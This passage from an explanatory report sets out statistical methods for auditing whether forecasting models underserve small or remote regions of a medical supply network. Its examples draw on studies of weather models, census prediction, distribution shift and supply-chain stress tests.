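where σᵣ² is the sampling variance of region r's own figure. For a success rate p measured on n records, σᵣ² is p(1 − p)/n. In one of their simulations, 100 groups all have a true success rate of 80% and 50 records each. The true variance is zero, but a typical group's measured rate is off by 5.7 points. The best and worst groups would usually be about 28 points apart. An auditor who didn't know the truth would probably write a worried report about the group at the bottom.

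The remedy is to subtract the average σᵣ² from the measured variance. Lum and colleagues found that this works for a single estimate but fails with bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the records to see how much a result varies, because each resample adds a second round of noise. When all groups truly performed equally, 95% intervals from ordinary bootstrapping never contained the true variance in 1,000 runs, with or without this correction. After also correcting for the resampling noise, the intervals contained it in more than 99% of runs. When the groups truly differed, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance in 10% to 15% of runs, and the fully corrected ones in 93% to 95%.

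Another test used a model that predicts income from American census records. The share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to differ clearly by age and by race, but after the correction the data were also compatible with no difference. This doesn't prove that the model performed equally well for every group, since the smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, and a sample that small can't rule out a large gap.

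Some analysts deal with the noise by dropping small groups. In a supply audit, that would remove the regions that most need checking.

### How many orders an audit needs

An auditor can estimate in advance how much data will settle the question. Suppose each order either arrives complete or doesn't, and the aim is to tell a region with a fill rate of 90% from one with 95%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of orders needed from each region is about

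n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.95, this is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 orders. A region that places 20 orders a month takes nearly 22 months to reach that number.

| Fill rates compared | Orders per region | Time at 20 orders a month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 93% | 2,210 | 9 years |
| 95% and 90% | 430 | 22 months |
| 95% and 85% | 140 | 7 months |
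| 95% and 75% | 47 | 10 weeks |

A quarterly review is therefore unlikely to detect a moderate gap. With three months of orders from each region, the chance of detecting the difference between fill rates of 90% and 95% is only about 18%, so a review that finds no gap gives the manager very little evidence that none exists.

An auditor who compares the small region with the rest of the network needs only about 185 orders from that region, or just over nine months' worth, because the network's rate is known almost exactly. It would also help to record how many units arrived instead of only whether the order was complete.

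The formula assumes independent orders, but five orders on the same lorry tend to arrive or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, each order carries less than half as much information, and the number of orders needed rises from 430 to about 950. Units are even less independent than orders, so a missing crate of 500 gloves should count as one failure, not 500.

Testing many regions also produces false alarms. If 50 regions all have the same fill rate, testing each at the 5% level will flag two or three on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 50, but then each region needs about 940 orders, or nearly four years' worth. An operator may sensibly accept some false alarms instead, because phoning a clinic unnecessarily to ask whether its deliveries are large enough does far less harm than missing a real shortage.

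### Borrowing strength from other regions

A hierarchical estimate combines a region's own figure with the average of the others. Its simplest form is

estimate = w × region's own rate + (1 − w) × network average,

with w = τ² / (τ² + σᵣ²). Here τ² is the true variance between regions and σᵣ² is again the sampling variance. A region with many orders has a small σᵣ² and keeps nearly all of its own result. A region with few orders moves towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

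Suppose the network's average fill rate is 95% and true regional rates typically differ from it by two percentage points. A clinic district receives 16 of its first 20 orders in full, or 80%. The weight w is only 0.14, so the estimate is 92.8%. That is a reasonable guess after one month, because most districts with a month this bad are ordinary ones that had bad luck.

But suppose the district's true rate is 80%. After a year and 240 orders, w has risen to 0.67 and the estimate is still 85%. The method has removed a third of a real gap because it treats districts 15 points below average as very rare. Across all regions, the estimates are more accurate than the raw rates, but they are less accurate for the few truly unusual regions that the audit is meant to find.

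Shrinking the estimate towards the average of similar regions reduces the problem. If remote districts average 85%, the first month's estimate for this one would be just under 85% instead of 92.8%. But the auditor has to decide which regions count as similar, and a bad choice hides the gap again. It's safer to publish the raw rate, its margin of error and the shrunken estimate together.

### Searching for areas nobody named

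The shortage may follow a river valley or a bus route rather than administrative boundaries. A spatial scan statistic searches for such areas by moving a window of varying size across the map and comparing the failure rate inside with the rate outside each time. Kulldorff's version has been a standard tool for finding disease hotspots. Lettich and colleagues describe how Sacharidis and colleagues adapted it to find places where a model's decisions differ from those elsewhere.

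Each window gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the records fit separate failure rates inside and outside the window than a single rate for the whole network. Suppose 100 of a network's 2,000 orders went unfilled, and one window contains 100 orders, of which 15 went unfilled. The failure rate is 15% inside the window and 4.5% outside, and the score is 7.6. If the auditor had picked this window beforehand, chance alone would produce so many failures roughly once in 10,000 times.

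However, the search picked the area because it looked bad. If each search examined 5,000 windows of that size, chance alone would produce a window like this one on average once every two searches, even in a network with no regional gap. The standard solution is to shuffle the failures at random among the orders, repeat the whole search, and note the highest score. After 999 shuffles, the auditor takes the real hotspot seriously only if its score is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Since orders on one lorry fail together, it is better to shuffle whole deliveries than individual orders.

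Automatic subgroup search does the same for groups defined by shared characteristics instead of location. It might find that the model fails small clinics that keep paper records and order refrigerated goods. Combining up to three of ten yes-or-no characteristics produces 1,160 groups, and testing each at the 5% level would give 58 false alarms on average even if the model served every group equally well. To reduce false alarms, the auditor can search one half of the records and test only the few worst groups on the other half. This leaves only half the records for testing, which is a serious drawback when a region has only 20 orders a month.

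### Six weather models by country and income

The most detailed public example of a geographical audit is from weather forecasting. In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) compared six AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, NeuralGCM, Spherical CNN and a model by Ryan Keisler. They grouped the forecasts by territory, United Nations subregion, the World Bank's four income classes, and land or water, whereas developers usually judge such models by their average error over the whole Earth.

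The evaluation used forecasts for 2020, at 12-hour intervals up to ten days ahead, on a grid with squares 1.5 degrees wide. It scored temperature in the lower atmosphere and a measure of the pressure pattern higher up, using root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. A square on a border counted for both countries, because otherwise some small territories would have had no data. The table shows the largest difference in temperature error between any two groups, in degrees Celsius.

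| Grouping | Groups | GraphCast, 12 hours | GraphCast, 3 days | GraphCast, 10 days | FuXi, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 231 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 4.51 | 3.91 |
| Subregion | 23 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 4.08 | 3.53 |
| Income class | 4 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 1.60 |
| Land or water | 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

All six models performed unequally across groups in all four groupings, and the gaps generally grew quickly in forecasts beyond three days. NeuralGCM tended to have the smallest gaps in short-range forecasts, and FuXi in forecasts from about a week onwards. Removing unusual territories and subregions reduced the gaps slightly but didn't change the pattern. The variance between groups showed a similar pattern.

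An auditor who checked only whether the models did worse in poor countries would have got opposite answers for tomorrow's weather and next week's. Twelve hours ahead, four of the six models had their largest temperature errors in low-income countries. By 48 hours, errors rose with income for every model and both quantities, and the gap kept growing with the length of the forecast.

Larger errors in rich countries don't show that the models neglect them. Many rich countries lie in temperate latitudes, where temperatures vary more from day to day than in the tropics, and an error in degrees doesn't adjust for that. Tichy and colleagues describe a similar problem with sales. Masi and Balestriero mention a measure that adjusts for scale but base their comparison on the raw error, and they leave the causes to later research. A score relative to each country's normal variability might shrink the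 income gap or even reverse it.

The comparison of land and water can also mislead. FuXi's temperature gap falls to 0.0007 degrees at seven and a half days because the two lines are crossing. The model is more accurate over land before that point and more accurate over water afterwards, so the small gap does not show that it performs equally well over both throughout.

A supply audit should test forecasts made as far ahead as the operator plans. Sierra Leone distributes medicines once a quarter, so auditors would learn little about its shortages by comparing one-week-ahead forecasts across regions.

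### When a good method for the total is a bad one locally

An audit can also change which model the operator should buy. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasting methods on monthly spending at the Field Nation marketplace. The company's own method takes spending from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. Over the same test periods, it ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting the marketplace's total spending but 17th at forecasting spending by individual customers.

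The total is easy to forecast because customers' ups and downs cancel out. In a typical month it moves by 7% of its average level, while the figure for the median customer is 32%. Islam and Mohammed then split the customers into groups by size and ranked the 19 methods by their median weighted error on each group's total.

| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank of the company's method |
|---|---|---|
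| 1 | 5,779 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 |

Most of the fall came with the first split, so even a rough breakdown was informative here. In the M5 data from Walmart, however, a similar method ranked first of seven for the whole market, the three states and the ten stores. It came last only when the researchers scored each product in each store. A regional total can be as misleading as a national one, so an auditor of hospital supply should check each product at each clinic where the records allow it.

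The forecast intervals failed in the same places as the forecasts. The company's 95% intervals contained the actual figure 92% of the time for customers with steady demand, but only about 74% of the time for customers with sporadic or very irregular demand. A planner who relied on those intervals would expect the actual figure to fall outside them one month in 20, when it would do so about one month in four. On the Walmart data, coverage fell to 68% for the most irregular products.

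The two most accurate methods for individual customers were neural networks trained on all customers together, so these results don't count against pooled models. In this case, the average hid the weakness of a simple rule, and using a pooled model instead fixed the problem. Using one of the pooled networks for everyone achieved 52% of the improvement possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 55% from choosing methods separately for each customer.

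The study covers customers of one American company, Field Nation, not regions. Field Nation doesn't forecast for customers with less than 13 months of history, and Islam and Mohammed disclose that they could score only 1,887 of the 5,779 customers. A regional audit should likewise list every region that couldn't be scored, because a region with too few records to appear in the results may be the worst served.

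### When unequal results don't mean a faulty model

If the auditor finds a gap that is too large to be due to chance and appears on several maps, the model may still be the best possible. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally when groups' data differ. Their analysis covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a clinic will run out of a medicine next month.

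In one hypothetical region, each clinic's risk of running out of stock is either 5% or 95%, depending on whether a delivery is due. In another, every risk is either 40% or 60%. A model that estimates every risk exactly and always predicts the more likely outcome will be wrong 5% of the time in the first region and 40% of the time in the second. Retraining cannot narrow that gap, but more spare stock in the second region would still protect its patients.

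Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking whether a difference in the mix of cases explains the gap. Suppose the weighted error is 10% for steady products and 50% for erratic ones in both the city and the remote region. Steady products account for 80% of the city's demand and 20% of the remote region's. The city's error is then 18% and the remote region's is 42%. If the auditor reweights the city's records to match the remote region's mix, the city's error also becomes 42%, and the 24-point gap disappears.

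If the gap remains after reweighting, the same inputs probably mean different things in different places, as patient numbers do in the dressings example. Adding the region as an input should then improve the model. Pfohl and colleagues used this approach to compare predictions of income and public health insurance from American census data. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in the income predictions. They explained less of the gap in the insurance predictions, which improved for nearly every group when race and ethnicity were added as an input.

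Reweighting can hide a model's faults, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. The 50% error on erratic products may be unavoidable, or it may come from training with absolute error, which produced forecasts that were far too low for highly variable products in the JD.com study. The model passes the reweighting test in both cases, because its error on erratic products is equally high in every region and the remote region has more of these products. To tell which case applies, the auditor needs another forecast for the same products, such as last year's figure or the output of a model trained with a different loss. If that forecast is clearly better in the remote region, the operator's model is at fault there, whatever the mix of products.

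None of these comparisons can fix unrepresentative records. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when the data include only selected cases, both the plain and reweighted comparisons can mislead unless the analyst knows how the cases were selected. If clinics stop reporting during outbreaks, an audit of the surviving reports may find equal errors in every region. The auditor should therefore count missing reports by region before comparing anything else. If half of a region's reports are missing, visiting the region is more useful than improving the statistic. Assessing how a model will perform in regions with no records requires a different kind of test.

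## Testing regions and conditions the record does not cover

Ten weeks without a serious shortage are weak evidence that a clinic is safe. If the chance of a shortage were 26% each week, independently of other weeks, a clinic would still get through ten weeks without one about one time in 20. After 150 good weeks, the same reasoning rules out only rates above 2% a week, or about one shortage a year. This reasoning also assumes that future weeks will resemble past ones. If a region has never had an epidemic or lost its only road, its record does not show how badly the model would do then.

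A good average for the whole network doesn't help, because a region with few records barely affects it.

To test a model on a region or crisis that the record does not cover, an operator has to approximate those conditions with existing data, and every approximation leaves something out.

### Holding out whole regions

The most direct test is to treat a well-recorded region as if it were new. The operator removes all of that region's records, trains the model on the rest, forecasts the region's demand and compares the forecasts with what the region needed. Repeating this for every region gives a separate error for each. With 50 regions, the operator has to train 50 models, or ten if it removes five regions at a time.

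The usual test holds out records at random, which makes forecasting much easier than it is for a new clinic with no records in the training data. If week 14 at a clinic is in the test data, weeks 13 and 15 are probably in the training data, so the model has already learned that clinic's level of demand.

The operator also has to decide which information to hide from the model. A new clinic has no past orders, so a test that simulates one should leave the held-out clinic's past orders out of the model's inputs as well as its training data. If an epidemic reached every region in the same month, the other regions' records would show it, so the model should train only on earlier dates. The operator can also hold out conditions, for example by training the model without outbreak weeks and then testing its forecasts for those weeks.

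This test works only for regions that have records, which may differ from regions that have none. If stockouts hid demand in the held-out region, a forecast that is too low will still look accurate.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Environmental scientists call this kind of test spatial cross-validation. They use it to check maps of quantities such as forest biomass, which they predict from satellite images because field measurements cover few places. They disagree about whether the test overstates the maps' errors.

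The choice of test can greatly change a model's score. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) collects several examples that use R², the share of variation a model accounts for. R² for a forest map of central Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test. R² for a global map of nematodes, which are tiny worms, was 0.46 with random test points but 0.19 with spatially separate ones. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a comparison in which random testing gave estimates up to 40% more optimistic.

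Wadoux and colleagues, the main critics of holding out whole areas, argue that this forces a model to extrapolate further than it does in real use, so the test overstates its error. Their simulation confirmed this for training points scattered at random. But when the points were clustered, random testing considerably overstated accuracy.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended that simulation, which predicts forest biomass in part of the Amazon from 28 inputs. They recommend choosing test points that are about as far from the training points as the places where the map will be used are. Matching distances this way gave a reliable estimate of the true error in every setting except a completely separate region, where every method, including spatial cross-validation, underestimated the error. Linnenbrink helped develop the distance-matching method, so an independent comparison would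 be useful.

Testing a model on regions left out of its training probably overstates next year's total error across a supply network if most demand will come from clinics with long records. The same test may still understate the error for a remote region with no records. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) makes a related distinction between judging a model and judging the accuracy of one particular map.

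Both sides agree that the best test is a random sample of the places where the model will be used. Ecologists often can't get one, but a supply operator could draw ten clinics at random from each region, including clinics with no usable records, and pay someone to spend a few weeks recording everything patients need. The operator should sample each region separately because, if 5% of clinics are remote, a sample of 30 from the whole network would probably include only one or two of them.

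### The area of applicability

An operator can also check whether a new clinic resembles any clinic in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error should hold on average. Their method needs the training data, the inputs for each new place and a measure of how much each input matters to the model, but no demand records from the new place.

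Suppose a model uses two inputs, patients per week and hours of travel from the depot. Across the training clinics, the standard deviations are 40 patients and two hours, and patient numbers are twice as important as travel time in the model. A new clinic expects 60 patients a week and is 11 hours away. The most similar training clinic has 80 patients a week and is seven hours away.

The planner divides each difference by its standard deviation and multiplies it by its importance. That gives 20/40 × 2 = 1 for patients and 4/2 × 1 = 2 for travel. The distance between the clinics is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. If the average distance between pairs of training clinics is 2.8, the new clinic's dissimilarity index is

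2.24 / 2.8 = 0.80.

To set a threshold, the planner calculates the same index for each training clinic, using the distance to the nearest clinic outside its own test group. Meyer and Pebesma recommend the 95th percentile of these values. If that is 0.6, the new clinic lies outside the area of applicability. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on a software package, describes a later version of the method that sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A clinic near the threshold could therefore fall inside the area under one rule and outside it under the other.

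Meyer and Pebesma chose their threshold using 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. In one of them, the model's cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from zero to one. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability but 0.38 outside it. The index correlated with the true error at 0.71. The spread of predictions among the trees of a random forest, a common measure of uncertainty, showed a very different pattern from the errors.

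These simulations favoured the method because the inputs almost completely determined the outcome. Demand for medicines is unlikely to be so predictable. A high index means that nobody has tested the model in a place like this, which is a good reason to collect data there first. The forecast may still be right, since the pattern learned elsewhere may hold there too.

A clinic can also pass a similarity check because it resembles a single unusual clinic in the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts nearby training points. Neither measure helps if the clinic's inputs look normal but its patients need different amounts of supplies.

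### Measuring distribution shift

A planner may want to compare a whole region with the training data instead of checking clinics one at a time. The population stability index does this for one input. The planner divides the input into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p),

where p is a band's share of the training data and q is its share of the region's data.

| Patients per week | Training data | Remote region | Contribution to PSI |
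|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | 60% | 0.44 |
| 50 to 99 | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 100 to 149 | 30% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.76 |

A population stability index below 0.10 is usually taken to mean little shift, and one above 0.25 to require action. But Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these limits without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real shifts. Chance alone tends to produce a higher index in smaller regions. With plentiful training data, B bands and n records from the region, the index averages about (B − 1)/n even when the region is identical to the rest of the network. With ten bands and 36 records, that average is 0.25, so such a region would exceed the limit for action nearly half the time.

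The index also ignores how far apart the bands are. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, values in one dataset would have to move to match the other. If every clinic is at the middle of its band, the distance in the table is 30 patients. If the largest clinics had 1,000 patients instead of about 125, the distance would rise to 205, but the stability index would stay at 0.76. The distance is in the units of the input, so a planner has to rescale inputs before combining them.

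Maximum mean discrepancy compares many inputs at once. The planner chooses a formula that scores the similarity of any two records, then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the training data + average similarity within the region − 2 × average similarity between them.

The measure is zero when the two datasets match. In the table, it is about 0.17 with a common formula in which similarity falls to 0.61 when two records differ by 50 patients. The number has no natural unit, so planners usually shuffle the records between the two datasets many times to see how large a value could arise by chance. The measure can detect unusual combinations, such as large clinics far from the depot, even when clinic sizes and distances each look normal. But a poorly chosen similarity formula can hide a real difference.

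*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares regions by how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. Using a model trained on 2014 data from California, it compares the contributions in that data with those in 2018 data from each state and Puerto Rico. California's 2018 data was the most similar and Puerto Rico's the most different. The method needs no outcomes from the new region, so it can't show whether the predictions there were right.

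### When shift measures mislead

A large shift can be harmless. If every patient needs two dressings and the model has learned this correctly, it will forecast well for the remote region in the table despite the index of 0.76. The region's clinics are smaller, but each patient there still needs two dressings.

The reverse case, where the inputs look the same but the forecast is wrong, is more dangerous. In the earlier dressings example, only the number of dressings per patient differed between city and remote clinics. A comparison of patient numbers would show no shift, even though the remote forecast was 63% too low. Any test that uses only the model's inputs, including the area of applicability, has this problem.

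*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's error rises, to avoid false alarms. New outcomes are often missing, so the researchers train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. They tested this on 250 datasets from other states and years for each US state's income model. However, the second model is trained on data from its home state, so it could also miss errors in a remote region where patients take spare dressings home.

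### Separating changed inputs from changed relationships

Once a region has some demand records, an analyst can estimate how much of its extra error comes from different inputs and how much from a different relationship between inputs and demand. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for this, which compares the region with the training data on the kinds of case that appear in both.

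Suppose small clinics account for 25% of demand in the city and 75% in the remote region. In the city, the model's error is 20% for small clinics and 8% for large ones. In the remote region, its error is 40% for small clinics and 28% for large ones. Cai and colleagues' formula gives a shared mix in which small and large clinics each account for half of demand.

| Records used | Weighted error | Change |
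|---|---|---|
| City clinics in the city's mix | 11% | |
| City clinics in the shared mix | 14% | +3 points |
| Remote clinics in the shared mix | 34% | +20 points |
| Remote clinics in the remote mix | 37% | +3 points |

When both regions have the same mix of clinics, 20 points of the 26-point gap remain because the relationship between inputs and demand differs between the regions. When there are many inputs, the analyst trains a separate model to predict which region each record came from, then gives the most weight to records that the model can't confidently assign to either region.

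The result can point to a remedy. Cai and colleagues tested this with models that predict whether Americans have jobs. A model trained in West Virginia without information on education was 70% accurate there but 61% in Maryland. The method attributed the drop to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A model trained mostly on people aged 25 or under had a different problem, which the team fixed by reweighting the existing data, raising accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data included nobody over 25, the model needed new data from older people.

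These examples have known causes by design, so real cases may be harder to diagnose. The method also needs some overlap between regions, because it has nothing to compare if the remote region has no clinic like any in the city. Stockouts can mislead it too, because a clinic records fewer units per patient when it runs out, which looks like a changed relationship.

Averages can hide local problems here too, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first checks whether either kind of shift has caused a large loss of accuracy in any subgroup. It also warns that staff can learn to ignore alarms if they receive them for negligible shifts.

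### Regional examples from census and traffic data

Changed relationships seem to be common in practice. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang, Namkoong and colleagues, reports this pattern after applying this method to XGBoost models moved between places or periods.

| Trained on data from | Used in | Prediction | Loss of accuracy | Share from changed relationship |
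|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mississippi | Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 points | 82% |
| New York City | Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Nebraska | Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| California | Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 points | 60% |
| New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |

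The taxi example is the closest to freight. A journey with the same recorded details took a different time in Bogotá, and a delivery model could get travel times wrong in the same way.

Liu and colleagues found 169 cases in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. They report in one passage that a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes was the main cause in 80% of these cases, and in another that it caused over half the loss in 87%. Either figure suggests that planners shouldn't rely on input checks alone. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the comparison to eight datasets and again found that changed relationships were the most common kind of shift. Training methods designed for robustness, including distributionally robust optimisation, did no better than ordinary ones.

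Information about the new place helped more. Liu and colleagues noticed that the Californian income model did badly for educated Puerto Ricans in jobs that usually require good communication. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same addition did not significantly improve the model in South Dakota. Adding an input for spare dressings to a supply model might similarly correct the forecast for one remote region but not for another.

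They also tried adding 250 Puerto Rican records to the training data. Records from the group with the worst mismatch improved the models more than records chosen at random. This is useful to a health service that can afford only a few clinic visits, although the service needs some local data to identify that group.

Namkoong explains in a set of lecture slides that he doesn't expect one model to do well everywhere when relationships differ between places. This is another reason to include the region as an input to a pooled supply model.

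### Time to recover and time to survive

Even a perfect forecast doesn't help if the factory has flooded. David Simchi-Levi, a supply chain researcher now at Purdue University, developed a stress test for supply networks, similar to those regulators apply to banks. The planner first maps the suppliers, plants and distributors (SCDigest, 2020). The planner can then use a computer model of that network to simulate disruptions and see how long supplies would last (SupplyChainBrain, *A New Supply-Chain Resilience Stress Test*, 2020).

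Time to recover is how long a plant, port or supplier takes to return to full capacity. Time to survive is how long the network can keep meeting demand in the meantime. If time to recover is longer than time to survive, there will be a shortage.

Suppose a remote hospital region needs 100 units of intravenous fluid a week and has 240 in stock. Its main plant closes and needs ten weeks to recover, while a second supplier continues to send 40 units a week. The region's time to survive is

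240 / (100 − 40) = 4 weeks.

It would then be short 60 units a week for six weeks, or 360 units in total. To last all ten weeks, it would need 600 units in stock or 76 a week from the second supplier.

This test can repeat the forecasting model's error. If the records show a need of only 60 units a week, the calculation becomes 240 / (60 − 40), or 12 weeks. That is two weeks longer than the plant needs to recover, so the region appears safe, but it would actually run out after four weeks.

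Recovery times are also uncertain. Simchi-Levi, working with the car parts supplier Denso, found that a ten-day interruption at a semiconductor wafer plant could take six to 12 months to overcome, according to the Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026). A planner who asks only when the plant will reopen could badly underestimate the delay. Baudin (2020), a manufacturing consultant, criticises the method because it appears to treat suppliers as either open or closed. Baxter's plant recovered gradually after Hurricane Helene, so a hospital planner should also test partial closures.

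Companies that run this test measure lost revenue and profit, as SupplyChainBrain's *A Stress Test for Supply Chains, Part 2* (2021) explains. At £2 a unit, the 360 missing units would cost a supplier £720 in sales. A hospital planner should instead report how many units of each product are missing in each region.

### Removing a plant, a road and emergency freight together

A region may survive any single disruption but not several at once. In an invented four-week test, the city needs 1,900 units a week and has 3,800 in stock, while the remote region needs 100 a week and has 150 in stock. A plant closure halves routine deliveries everywhere. A road closure stops routine deliveries to the remote region for the first two weeks. An outside supplier can fly 50 emergency units a week to the remote region.

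| Removed | City shortage | Remote shortage | National fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Plant and road | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Plant and emergency freight | 0 | 50 | 99.4% |
| Road and emergency freight | 0 | 50 | 99.4% |
| All three | 0 | 150 | 98.1% |

If the planner removed only one thing at a time, the fill rate would be 100% in every test. Removing all three at once leaves the remote region 150 units short of the 400 it needs, yet the national fill rate is still 98.1%.

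A network with 20 plants and routes in total has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the planner can start with those that share a likely cause, such as a plant and a road on the same flood plain. A low forecast can be another shared cause if one model forecasts both freight and hospital demand. The simulation can't include a dependency that nobody has mapped, such as two suppliers that buy their plastic bags from the same factory.

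### Checks from outside the model

Each of these tests depends on demand or stock figures that may be wrong. The simplest check on stock is a physical count. If a clinic started the month with 80 boxes, received 60 and recorded using 60, it should have 80 left. If staff find only 55, 25 boxes have been used, lost, stolen or thrown away without a record. The count shows how many boxes are missing but not why. Accurate stock records also don't mean that a clinic is well supplied, since its shelves may be empty.

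A log of unfilled requests records some of the demand that stock couldn't meet, but it can include exaggerated requests and leaves out patients who have stopped coming.

A simple population forecast may reveal some of that missing demand. If it gives 100 units a week and the model forecasts 60, someone should phone the clinic. Sierra Leone's system used a population estimate in training. But for an independent check, an operator should keep the estimate out of the model and not base it on the same incomplete records.

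### Repeated local validation

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that hospitals should test every model they buy or build on their own data. He expects models based purely on biology to work everywhere. But admissions, staffing and discharge procedures vary so much that he sees no reason for an operational model to work the same way in Palo Alto and Mumbai, according to Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He suggests that hospitals share methods for training and testing models, so each can build a local one if necessary. Suppliers have less reason to do this because, he says, they can "learn the model once and sell it 10 times".

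Shah's examples include hospital readmissions and sepsis, but not supplies. Cai and colleagues cite a sepsis model, used in hundreds of American hospitals, that performed substantially worse than its vendor had claimed. Liu and colleagues also support local testing. When they used a small amount of data from Puerto Rico to choose settings for the Californian income model, its accuracy in Puerto Rico improved.

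A single test before launch isn't enough, because a new road or clinic can change local demand. An operator could repeat the test after each season and whenever the supplier updates the model. Each time, it would compare forecasts made before the deliveries with logged requests and check whether the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

If a region needs an average of 100 units a week and patients arrive independently, its weekly demand typically varies by about ten units. An 80% chance of detecting a forecast that is 10% too low then requires about eight weeks of data. A 5% underestimate takes about 31 weeks to detect with the same probability, while a 40% underestimate should be obvious almost immediately. But if clinics order in boxes of 20, detecting the 10% underestimate takes about three years. A small hospital may therefore need to pool its test results with those of similar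 hospitals, and it still can't validate the model for an epidemic that hasn't happened.

### Evidence that the tests predict failures

The best-known successful prediction comes from Simchi-Levi's stress test. In February 2020, he and a colleague predicted in Harvard Business Review that COVID-19's impact on supply chains would peak in mid-March and force thousands of companies to slow or close plants in the United States and Europe. News reports described widespread shutdowns in the week of 16 March. An article published by INFORMS (2021), a professional society for operations research, highlights the match between the prediction and these events and calls for a government stress test of supply chains.

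The forecast is useful evidence because it was made before the factories closed. However, lockdowns also began in several countries that month, so the closures don't prove the model's prediction that factories would run out of parts. This is also a single case, reported by Simchi-Levi's own university, and it involved factories rather than hospitals or small regions.

The evidence for the other tests is less directly about supply. Meyer and Pebesma compared their method with true errors in simulated maps, and Liu and colleagues measured real losses of accuracy in existing data. Neither study followed a supply network to see whether the regions that failed a test later ran short.

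An operator could collect this evidence by listing, before each storm season, the regions that fail the tests. Suppose ten of 50 regions fail, and six regions later have serious shortages, four of them on the list. A list of ten regions picked at random would include at least four of those six about once in 90 times. One storm could hit several neighbouring regions on the list, so the operator would need results from more than one season.
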